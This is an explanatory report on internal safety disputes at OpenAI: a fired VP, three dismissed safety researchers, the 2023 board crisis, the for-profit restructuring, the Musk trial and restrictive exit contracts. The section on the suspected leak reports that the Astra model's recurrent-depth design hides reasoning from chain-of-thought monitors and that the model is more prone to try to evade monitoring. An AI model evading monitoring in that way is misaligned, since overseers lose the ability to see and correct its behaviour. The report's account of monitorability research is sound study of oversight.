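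The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissal in February. Its sources said OpenAI had told Beiermeister that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. OpenAI praised her work in a statement, according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). TechSpot reported that the company also said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

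The timing is consistent with OpenAI firing Beiermeister over her objection. She objected to a product that Altman had announced himself, and she lost her job while OpenAI was still preparing to launch it. But there is no public evidence that anyone mentioned adult mode when firing her, or that managers had been angry about her objection. Unlike Aschenbrenner, she has not publicly described a conversation that connects her objection to her firing.

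The stated reason, a colleague's discrimination complaint, also differs from those in the other cases. Employers have to take such complaints seriously, and executives would find one harder to invent than a dispute over an old document. A false or exaggerated complaint could still have given them a convenient excuse. Outsiders don't know what the colleague alleged, what the investigators found or whether OpenAI has dismissed other executives over similar complaints.

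OpenAI's decision in March to shelve adult mode makes Beiermeister's objection look reasonable. Other employees also opposed the product, and none is publicly known to have been fired, which slightly weakens the case that she lost her job for objecting. But she was more senior than most of them, and an executive can obstruct a launch in ways that a junior employee can't.

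## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three researchers who worked on the safety of its models. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers called that a pretext and said OpenAI was punishing them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers.

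### Who they were and what they argued for

Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their jobs in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter they published on 8 October. Korbak had come from Anthropic to work on chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. He had been trying to find out why monitorability had dropped in Astra-class models. He was also the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

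Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, another outside evaluator. At OpenAI he tested models for behavior their developers did not intend, and he too worked on the breach investigation. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025, where she helped run its work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She had coined the term "pacing". By the three researchers' count, 394 OpenAI employees signed July's letter on the subject.

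The three researchers all wanted AI models' reasoning to stay readable. Before joining OpenAI, they had started a position paper on the subject, with two of them as lead authors. The paper asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results, and weigh monitorability alongside capability when deciding whether to train or deploy a model, according to The Next Web (2026). Researchers from most of the leading AI companies co-wrote it, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. At OpenAI, Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable.

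OpenAI officially agreed with them about this. In April 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Miles Wang and colleagues, 2026), published on the company's blog, called monitorability "an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy." A month later, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) said that independent evaluations play a critical role in safety.

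The three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of its systems visible and open to outsiders, according to a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). In their letter, they do not say whether they had asked leaders to change or delay Astra in particular, which makes it harder to classify their dismissal as a removal.

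### The suspected leak and the phones

On 1 September, The Information reported that a secret technique behind Astra improved the model's performance while making its reasoning steps less visible to people. Eight days later, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI to ask about technical changes called "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). A model with recurrent depth runs its intermediate results through the same layers several times before producing the next word. That extra work takes the form of long lists of numbers, not text, so someone who reads only the chain of thought can miss it. Blumenthal wrote that OpenAI had acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor and more prone to try to evade monitoring.

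OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source. It had good reason to, since competitors could copy the design. Korbak was an obvious person to question, regardless of what managers thought of his opinions, because he studied this property of Astra.

The Journal reported that OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. California law restricts employers' access to employees' personal messages but lets employers request messages relevant to a misconduct investigation, so the request may have been lawful.

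OpenAI reportedly found that Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, were set to delete messages automatically after a certain time. Constantin says all three researchers had such chats, whereas Free Press Journal mentions only "some of them". Greenblatt had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, so Korbak and Balesni probably had legitimate business with him for at least part of the summer.

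Disappearing messages look suspicious in a leak investigation because an employer will ask why an ordinary work conversation took place on a private phone and left no record. But many people who worry about security turn the feature on by habit, and using it doesn't show what they wrote. It may also have deleted messages that could have cleared the researchers.

The Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. According to Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the three were then accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The inquiry that led to this accusation had begun over a different matter, a leak to journalists.

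The three wrote that they were not The Information's source and did not know who was. They said the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That is plausible, because a company that hears a rival's less readable design works better has more reason to copy it. Still, somebody who wanted public pressure on OpenAI might have leaked the same story, so the damage to their efforts doesn't prove they weren't the source. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of leaking to The Information.

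### The two accounts

OpenAI defended the dismissals mostly in short statements. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) quotes the first, from 1 October. The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026) quotes parts of a longer statement from 9 October, the day after the researchers published their letter. The researchers responded in that letter and in posts on X.

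| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI fire them? | They broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information", more than once | They put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests |
| Did they share confidential material? | They mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures; OpenAI has not said what it was | No, and Balesni removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them |
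| Was contact with METR the reason? | The mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator | Korbak says it was the only reason OpenAI gave him |
| Were the rules clear? | Yes | No, because OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation |
| Did OpenAI explain itself to them? | It described a "thorough investigation" but published no findings | Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, without details, and put nothing in writing |
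| Was it retaliation? | No, the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" | Yes, and the stated grounds were pretexts |

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI told him on his exit call that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property.

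The two sides' accounts overlap more than the table shows. Korbak and Balesni both say OpenAI cited their contact with outsiders. The company told NPR that the problem went "beyond" such work, which implies that the work was part of it. However, it described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini and did not connect the firings to METR or the breach. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the information was confidential and whether the researchers had permission to share it.

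In his defense, Balesni conceded that he gave materials to outsiders after removing the details he considered sensitive. He wrote that he had checked with his managers throughout and discussed the work with board members and top executives. If his managers approved the versions he sent, OpenAI has a weak case against him. If they knew only in general terms what he was doing, he could have acted in good faith and still sent something they would have withheld.

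In their letter, the three researchers answered allegations about the leak, METR, Balesni's cross-company work and an executive's email. They also answered a rumor about a shared "board-level memo", which they said OpenAI had never raised with them. They did not mention the phones, Signal or Greenblatt, perhaps because they thought a messaging setting was irrelevant or because OpenAI had not given it as a reason. In its statement the next day, OpenAI referred to "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It may have meant the Signal chats, but it did not say so.

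OpenAI may also have dismissed the researchers because it had begun enforcing its rules more strictly, without any serious leak or intent to retaliate. Its staff had complained for years that employees could see and share too much, and the company had strong reason to be stricter after July. The researchers themselves suspected that norms had shifted and wrote that conduct "considered normal last month" now seemed to be grounds for dismissal. If this explanation is right, OpenAI treated them unfairly, but not because of their opinions. However, a company tightening its rules would normally announce the change and warn people first, so the explanation is weak unless OpenAI thought the breach was serious.

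It is still reasonable to suspect retaliation, because all three researchers had campaigned for the same things, yet OpenAI reportedly gave different reasons for each dismissal. But a single investigation could produce the same pattern, because investigators who look closely at three people will mostly find violations by those three. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of their colleagues also used disappearing messages or spoke as freely to METR.

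### Wang and the executive's email

OpenAI told Wang it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. This had no obvious connection to METR or to Astra.

By her account, she had permission to use the executive's inbox for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but IT did not, and she couldn't remove it herself. Her email program showed both inboxes together without marking which messages were hers. She opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes, and again asked IT to remove her access.

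If Wang's account is accurate, the mistake was largely OpenAI's, and dismissing her looks far out of proportion. Someone who was spying on an executive would probably not have reported it. OpenAI may have further evidence against her, such as a record that she opened several messages, but it has not disclosed any. Her account is the easiest of the three to check because her requests to IT and the email server's logs should have timestamps.

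Wang thought the company was also trying to discredit them. She wrote that staff were hearing "vague rumors" and warned her former colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

### How OpenAI could accept the advice and fire the advisers

The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. They made three recommendations:

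1. OpenAI should keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, and should not use the firings as an excuse to withdraw it.
2. OpenAI should preserve the monitorability of its most capable models. As long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they "should not move forward with developments that further decrease" it.
3. OpenAI should let its safety researchers talk openly with outside experts, publicly reaffirm that staff may raise concerns, and set out clearly how they may work with outside organizations.

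They also asked OpenAI to circulate the letter widely inside the company. The letter's tone is warm toward their former colleagues, and they called the Hugging Face investigation one of their proudest achievements.

OpenAI gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and added, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI said it had shared the memo with staff on Wednesday 7 October, the day before the letter appeared on X, so it must already have known what they were recommending.

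OpenAI could have agreed with the researchers and still fired them for another reason, just as a bank can share a security officer's views on fraud and still dismiss the officer for taking customer records home. On this reading, the memo helps OpenAI, because a company has less motive to punish opinions it shares. Pachocki had co-written the position paper and said publicly that he wanted to prevent a race into designs that can't be monitored.

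But the recommendations required little of OpenAI. The first was to keep a promise it had already made, and it could satisfy much of the third with a public statement and a set of written rules. Only the second would seriously constrain its products, since Astra was already less monitorable than earlier models. On that recommendation, OpenAI's public statement was more guarded than the memo, with the company saying that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry. A company can sincerely believe this and still keep building less monitorable models until its rivals agree to stop.

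Leaders could therefore have shared the researchers' general view and still found them inconvenient. Balesni was negotiating limits with other companies while OpenAI was preparing a model that those limits might have covered. His claim that directors and executives knew of this work makes it less likely that he was secretly disloyal, but it also suggests that senior people had tolerated his advocacy for some time before the firing.

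There is moderate evidence that contact with outside safety groups contributed to the dismissals, because Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI told them so and the company's statements partly support their account. The evidence that OpenAI fired the three for their opinions is weak. Neither conclusion applies well to Wang, whose stated offense involved no one outside the company.

### Colleagues and outside evaluators

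The researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. Fear would be a natural reaction to seeing three safety specialists leave without a clear explanation. However, the public evidence for it comes mainly from the three researchers, who have an interest in showing that the firings did harm. Frightened employees are unlikely to confirm or contradict their account in public. Forlini found continuing controversy within OpenAI, so at least some people there were still arguing about the decision.

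OpenAI has not cut off METR, despite fears that it would. OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, and in November it named METR as one of them. METR declined to comment on the firings.

OpenAI might have done this anyway, or the publicity might have made it harder to back out. The new arrangement does not necessarily restore the informal contact between experts that the researchers were defending. Assessors working under formal protocols can replace some of it, but an employee who notices something odd may still hesitate to message a friend at METR for a second opinion.

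### The questions from Congress

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Sam Altman about the "apparent whistleblowers" he had dismissed. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. According to Constantin, they asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

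"Whistleblower" may be the wrong word for the three researchers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities or to managers, but it does not cover private chats with an outside researcher. The three have mostly argued instead that they kept confidential information private and that dealing with outsiders was part of their jobs. An employee can deserve protection for doing that job even without exposing any wrongdoing.

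OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply to the lawmakers, due on 13 November. A letter from members of Congress, unlike a subpoena, does not oblige a company to answer. The following records would settle most of the dispute:

- OpenAI's written rules on outside contacts in August and September, including the date of any change.
- Korbak's messages to METR, which METR should also have.
- The materials Balesni shared, alongside the originals and his managers' replies.
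- Wang's requests to IT and the log of the messages she opened.
- Any surviving Signal messages, and what OpenAI's investigators concluded from them.
- OpenAI's treatment of other employees who had similar contacts.

OpenAI has a fair reason to keep the messages and materials private, since they could reveal how Astra works, but it could show them to the board's Safety and Security Committee or to an outside lawyer. Wang's requests to IT are unlikely to contain such secrets, and OpenAI could publish them with her consent.

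## The OpenAI board and the fight over becoming a for-profit company

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 included a board committee among the recipients of their letter. Earlier employees had more reason to expect help from the board, because until October 2025 it controlled the whole company and had no duty to make money for investors. The directors used that control to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days.

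### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $130.5 million in donations. That was far too little to pay for the chips it wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and put the nonprofit's board in charge of it. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, with the first investors limited to 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit would receive everything above the cap.

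Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), written by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, describes the other safeguards. Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, ahead of their own financial stakes. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. If OpenAI built AGI, the nonprofit would decide what to do with it. The Charter also committed OpenAI to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

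Safety staff who had lost an argument with every executive could still appeal to the board, whose directors had a legal duty to the mission and could fire the chief executive. Leopold Aschenbrenner did so in 2023 with his memo about security.

But the directors were part-time and got most of their information from the executives they supervised. Tasha McCauley, a director, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about growing doubts that the board's oversight was meaningful. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said those doubts came when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

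### What executives told the directors about Altman

In autumn 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The three outside members were McCauley, the policy researcher Helen Toner, and Adam D'Angelo, head of the website Quora.

The complaints about Altman came from senior executives. Sutskever, then chief scientist, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and eventually approached Toner. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, sent Altman and the board memos questioning his management, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. She told the court that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also testified that he was at times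 deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

The outside directors had reached similar conclusions. Toner testified about a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). McCauley said the board was hearing that others at OpenAI had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty.

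Some of the alleged falsehoods concerned the Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI shares with Microsoft. According to a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, Altman told directors in late 2022 that the safety board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

Murati accused Altman of misreporting legal advice about skipping this board for a later model, which The New Yorker identified as GPT-4 Turbo. According to the Journal, she checked with the company's top lawyer, who told her he had not given that advice.

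Any one of these incidents could have been an honest mistake, since a busy chief executive may confuse a pending approval with a finished one or hear a lawyer's "probably not" as a "no". But several people who worked closely with Altman described the same habit, and in both disputes over the Deployment Safety Board, his version of events would have made it easier to release a model.

The directors also had reason to think that Altman did not tell them everything. TechCrunch reported that, according to McCauley, Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before its launch. It also described Microsoft's unapproved test in India as one of the red flags that led to his dismissal.

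### Were these safety complaints?

Most of the complaints were about honesty. An executive who tells the board that her boss pits colleagues against each other is not raising a safety objection, even if she is right. There is no public evidence that anyone told the board in November 2023 that a particular product was about to hurt people, and nobody has traced serious harm to GPT-4 Turbo's release.

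The disputes over the Deployment Safety Board concerned both honesty and safety. A chief executive who misreports whether a model has passed its safety review is being dishonest, and he also risks the release of a model nobody has checked. Directors who rely on him for information then can't tell which of his other assurances to believe. OpenAI's directors could reasonably have considered their chief executive unfit to run a company like OpenAI without thinking that any current model was dangerous.

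On 17 November 2023 the board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no examples. Fan and Nguyen quote the statement in their law journal article on the crisis.

### Five days in November

The board made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company the same day. McCauley testified that directors then heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them, "There's been an evil coup." Microsoft offered jobs to anyone who wanted to leave. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman came back. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, also signed it.

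Critics have suggested that the employees were protecting their money, since many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. OpenAI's lawyers called the suggestion "outrageous" and wrote that there was no reason to doubt the employees' sincerity.

At least one signatory, Rosie Campbell, who worked on a safety team, told the jury that she signed the letter because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. So the letter is good evidence that employees wanted OpenAI to survive, but weaker evidence that they trusted Altman.

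The directors gave in late on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and former Salesforce co-head Bret Taylor and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't make the dismissal last, because the staff and Microsoft could have rebuilt most of the company elsewhere. The directors also erred by not preparing employees or Microsoft for the decision and by giving staff no evidence for an accusation that sounded vague. If they had made the dispute over the GPT-4 approvals public, they might have kept some safety staff on their side, though probably not enough to win.

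The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not a full report. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the summary, the old board dismissed him because of a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development.

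That mostly fits the later testimony, which was also about trust. But "product safety" is a narrow phrase. If a director stopped trusting Altman because of what he said about safety approvals, that loss of trust was about safety. The summary also doesn't mention the Deployment Safety Board.

OpenAI's lawyers later wrote that the company "emerged stronger than ever", with five new independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. The hotline gave employees a new way to raise objections, but they had also seen how little the board could do without their support.

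### The former employees' case against conversion

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it wanted to end its nonprofit's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund charitable work in health care, education and science.

Musk, a co-founder who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, was already suing the company for abandoning its original purpose. On 11 April 2025, 12 former employees, including Campbell, Daniel Kokotajlo and Gretchen Krueger, asked the judge to accept a brief opposing the new plan. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported that most of the 12 had worked on AI safety or policy.

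Later that month the campaign Not For Private Gain sent an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, who supervise the nonprofit. Ten former employees signed it, as did law professors, AI researchers and three Nobel laureates. Many of the former employees had joined OpenAI under the structure they were defending, though their objections were not internal because they had since left. Nisan Stiennon, who worked there from 2018 to 2020, said in a statement quoted by NBC DFW that "OpenAI may one day build technology that could get us all killed".

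**OpenAI used the promises of its Charter and nonprofit structure to recruit staff.** The 12 former employees wrote that executives had repeatedly stressed the structure's importance, according to The Star's *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025). Altman called nonprofit governance "critical" at a staff meeting in late 2020, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025). The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reported that some recruits turned down Google or Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit would keep OpenAI honest.

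OpenAI barely contests this. Its lawyers' letter to Bonta about a separate petition, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), quotes the 12 with approval to show that the 2019 structure had helped attract talent. It is less clear what the promise covered. The Charter doesn't mention the nonprofit's board, so staff who relied on nonprofit control were mostly relying on what executives told them.

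One of the 12, Todor Markov, went further and declared that the Charter had been a "smoke screen" that attracted idealistic people while "providing no real check" on OpenAI. Markov had moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. His claim complicates the others' argument, because if the Charter never restrained OpenAI, conversion would remove very little restraint. They could answer that a power is worth keeping even if nobody has used it well so far, because a braver board might use it well.

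The open letter argues, mainly from law, that nonprofit control was essential to the mission. The nonprofit's directors had to put its charitable purpose first, and the attorneys general could sue them if they didn't. The directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh its purpose against shareholders' interests, and only shareholders can sue them for getting the balance wrong. The 12 applied this to OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safer project, arguing that shareholders would have every reason to want the company to race ahead instead, "potentially cutting corners on safety to do so".

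The obvious objection to the letter is that in November 2023 the directors had all the control its signatories wanted to preserve, and it failed them within a week. The signatories seem to have recognized this problem, because they also asked for a board with its own staff, budget and information. Their better answer is that employees who threaten to leave can defeat a board but not an attorney general.

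**Conversion would break the promise and end the nonprofit's control.** This was true of the December plan, which would have made the nonprofit a minority shareholder. OpenAI replied publicly that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere", but this didn't address the former employees' fear that the nonprofit would lose control.

The judge declined to accept the brief, finding that it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions then before her.

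### OpenAI's answers on money

OpenAI mainly argued that it could not pursue its mission without far more capital. Its lawyers told Bonta that many potential investors had stayed away because of its unusual structure, and that others had invested only on condition that the structure change. Fortune reported that a $40 billion funding round depended on a restructuring by the end of the year. Meanwhile, Google had committed $75 billion to AI, and Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI.

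This is a serious argument, because a board devoted to humanity can do little good if its company no longer matters. But it assumes that the world is better off if OpenAI builds AGI first. The letter's signatories replied that the nonprofit's duty to the public was what mainly set OpenAI apart from its competitors, and that OpenAI was proposing to give it up. They also pointed out that investors' reported complaints were about the complicated profit caps. OpenAI had never explained why removing the caps required removing the board's control.

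They were right about that. OpenAI later removed the caps, kept a form of nonprofit control and completed its restructuring anyway.

OpenAI also argued that the nonprofit would become one of the best-resourced in history. The signatories answered that the nonprofit would only be exchanging one financial interest for another and would receive no payment for the control it gave up. They wrote that no price would be enough anyway, and compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to spend the money on other good causes.

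### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI retreated on 5 May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Not for Private Gain (2025) said a week later that this "might be a step in the right direction", but that OpenAI had published too few details. The caution was sensible because control could have meant only choosing the company's directors, who would then have had to weigh safety against profit like the directors of any other public benefit corporation.

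The conditions the two states set in October closed much of that gap by requiring OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. If a model would bring in $2 billion but testers feared it would help hackers attack hospitals, directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh the revenue against the danger, but OpenAI's directors could not consider the revenue.

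Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control, and must pay for experts the state hires to review the change. People who sit on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards must take yearly training on the duties they owe to each.

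The table compares the open letter's six main demands with the outcome, based on the conditions and on Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| What the letter asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| Leaders owe a legal duty to the mission | Partly: the company's directors must put it first only on safety and security |
| Profit and winning the race come second to the mission | Partly, with the same limit |
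| Attorneys general, directors and others with a special interest can enforce the duty | Partly: the attorneys general can enforce the nonprofit's duties and the new conditions |
| Investors' profits stay capped | No |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing with a safer project | Partly: the company adopted the Charter, but not in its certificate of incorporation |
| The nonprofit owns or governs AGI | No |

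The objectors did well compared with the December 2024 plan but lost a good deal compared with the 2019 structure. The nonprofit used to control every decision, including lobbying and how fast to expand. It now has a veto over safety decisions and the right to appoint the company's directors. Other shareholders can also remove directors with a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

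The Safety and Security Committee's veto also has weaknesses. A September 2024 document sets out the committee's powers, but OpenAI had not published it when the restructuring was completed. Directors who sit on both boards also have to switch between duties to the public and duties to shareholders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

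The financial result for the nonprofit was mixed. In January 2025 the press reported that it might get a stake worth about $30 billion. It ended up with 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, but lost its right to all profits above the caps, which could have been worth much more if OpenAI built AGI. It will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would give the nonprofit's directors a reason to favor speed when they decide whether a model is safe to release.

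### Who won the concessions?

The officials obtained most of this. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the former employees filed their brief. The Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI kept nonprofit control after "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. Taylor, OpenAI's chair, acknowledged that the company had changed its plan in discussions with the two states, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Unlike the former employees, either official had the power to go to court to stop the deal.

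The objectors probably still influenced the terms. They argued publicly for several safeguards that ended up in the conditions, and after OpenAI's retreat in May they pointed out that "control" might mean little. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter, which the letter had defended at length, "one of the key concessions". But the officials had their own legal and financial advisers and might have asked for the same things anyway. OpenAI's lawyers credited civic leaders as well as the states, and Musk's lawsuit was also putting pressure on the company.

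OpenAI's leaders changed their plan under pressure from people who could block the restructuring, so the change was not an accommodation. There is no public sign that an objection from their own staff had changed their minds before that.

### The trial of Musk's lawsuit

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in late April 2026. He wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs and award tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI argued that he was trying to damage a competitor of xAI, his own company.

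At the trial, former executives and directors testified under oath about matters that outsiders had mostly known from anonymous sources. However, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used this testimony to attack Altman's credibility. They therefore had little reason to bring out anything that favored him. Campbell's testimony was less one-sided. She criticized OpenAI, but conceded under questioning from its lawyers that its approach to safety was probably better than xAI's.

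Musk presented himself in court as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. But an OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk's plan for AGI on safety grounds, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission. They also did not have to decide whether Altman had lied to Murati or the board.

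Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS. It is unclear whether he has appealed. DW reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

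## Resignations and the contracts that limit what leavers may say

The former executives who testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI had to answer questions under oath. Most people who leave an AI company decide for themselves how much to say in public, but until May 2024 OpenAI pressed departing staff to promise never to criticize it.

### When a resignation counts as an objection

A resignation is an internal safety objection if the person leaving tells someone with authority that a risk is the reason. Daniel Kokotajlo's resignation from OpenAI in April 2024 meets this test. Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, told Sam Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more time and money guarding against AI's risks. By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. Jan Leike also argued with OpenAI executives for months before he left.

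Other departures are harder to classify. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. According to The American Bazaar, he reportedly complained in an internal message that the company had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use. His objection was more about candor than a particular danger. A safety researcher left Anthropic in early 2026 to study poetry and warned that "the world is in peril", according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. That warning was too broad to give leaders anything specific to change.

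An objector who resigns gives up unvested equity and soon loses up-to-date knowledge of what the company is doing. The company loses an expert and may find it harder to recruit others. Colleagues who share the objector's worries lose an ally in later arguments, as the superalignment team did when Ilya Sutskever stopped coming to work. But if the resignation attracts enough attention, their own warnings may become harder to dismiss.

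### OpenAI's exit contracts

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. Under its exit papers, departing staff had to sign a release within 60 days to keep even their vested units. The agreement they had to sign included a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. It also barred them from disclosing that the agreement existed, so people who signed could not explain their silence.

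Kokotajlo refused to sign and told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical. The company accepted his decision. He had expected to lose his equity, which was worth roughly $1.7 million and made up most of what his family owned.

Leopold Aschenbrenner also turned OpenAI down. The company fired him shortly before his first equity was due to vest, and he says it offered him close to $1 million in equity if he signed. This was a more ordinary bargain because he did not yet own the equity, and companies in many industries pay departing employees for silence. OpenAI's standard contract was harsher because the company threatened to take back pay that people had already earned.

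Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, the week Leike and Sutskever resigned. Altman wrote on X the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

On 22 May Vox published details from the documents. In April 2023 Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity. Several passages in those papers let OpenAI cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and the head of personnel had signed a letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disparagement agreement.

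Altman may still have been telling the truth. Chief executives sign long legal documents without reading them closely, and even one who had read a clause allowing the company to cancel equity might not know that staff were using it as a threat. Kwon cannot use that defense, because the condition was the main point of the letter he signed. OpenAI's senior leadership had therefore approved the practice, whatever Altman knew. Kwon said that his team had caught the problem about a month earlier and that he was responsible for how long it had lasted.

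OpenAI's claim that it never canceled anyone's equity is probably true, but the threat alone could keep employees quiet, because an employee will usually give up a few critical posts to keep $1.7 million.

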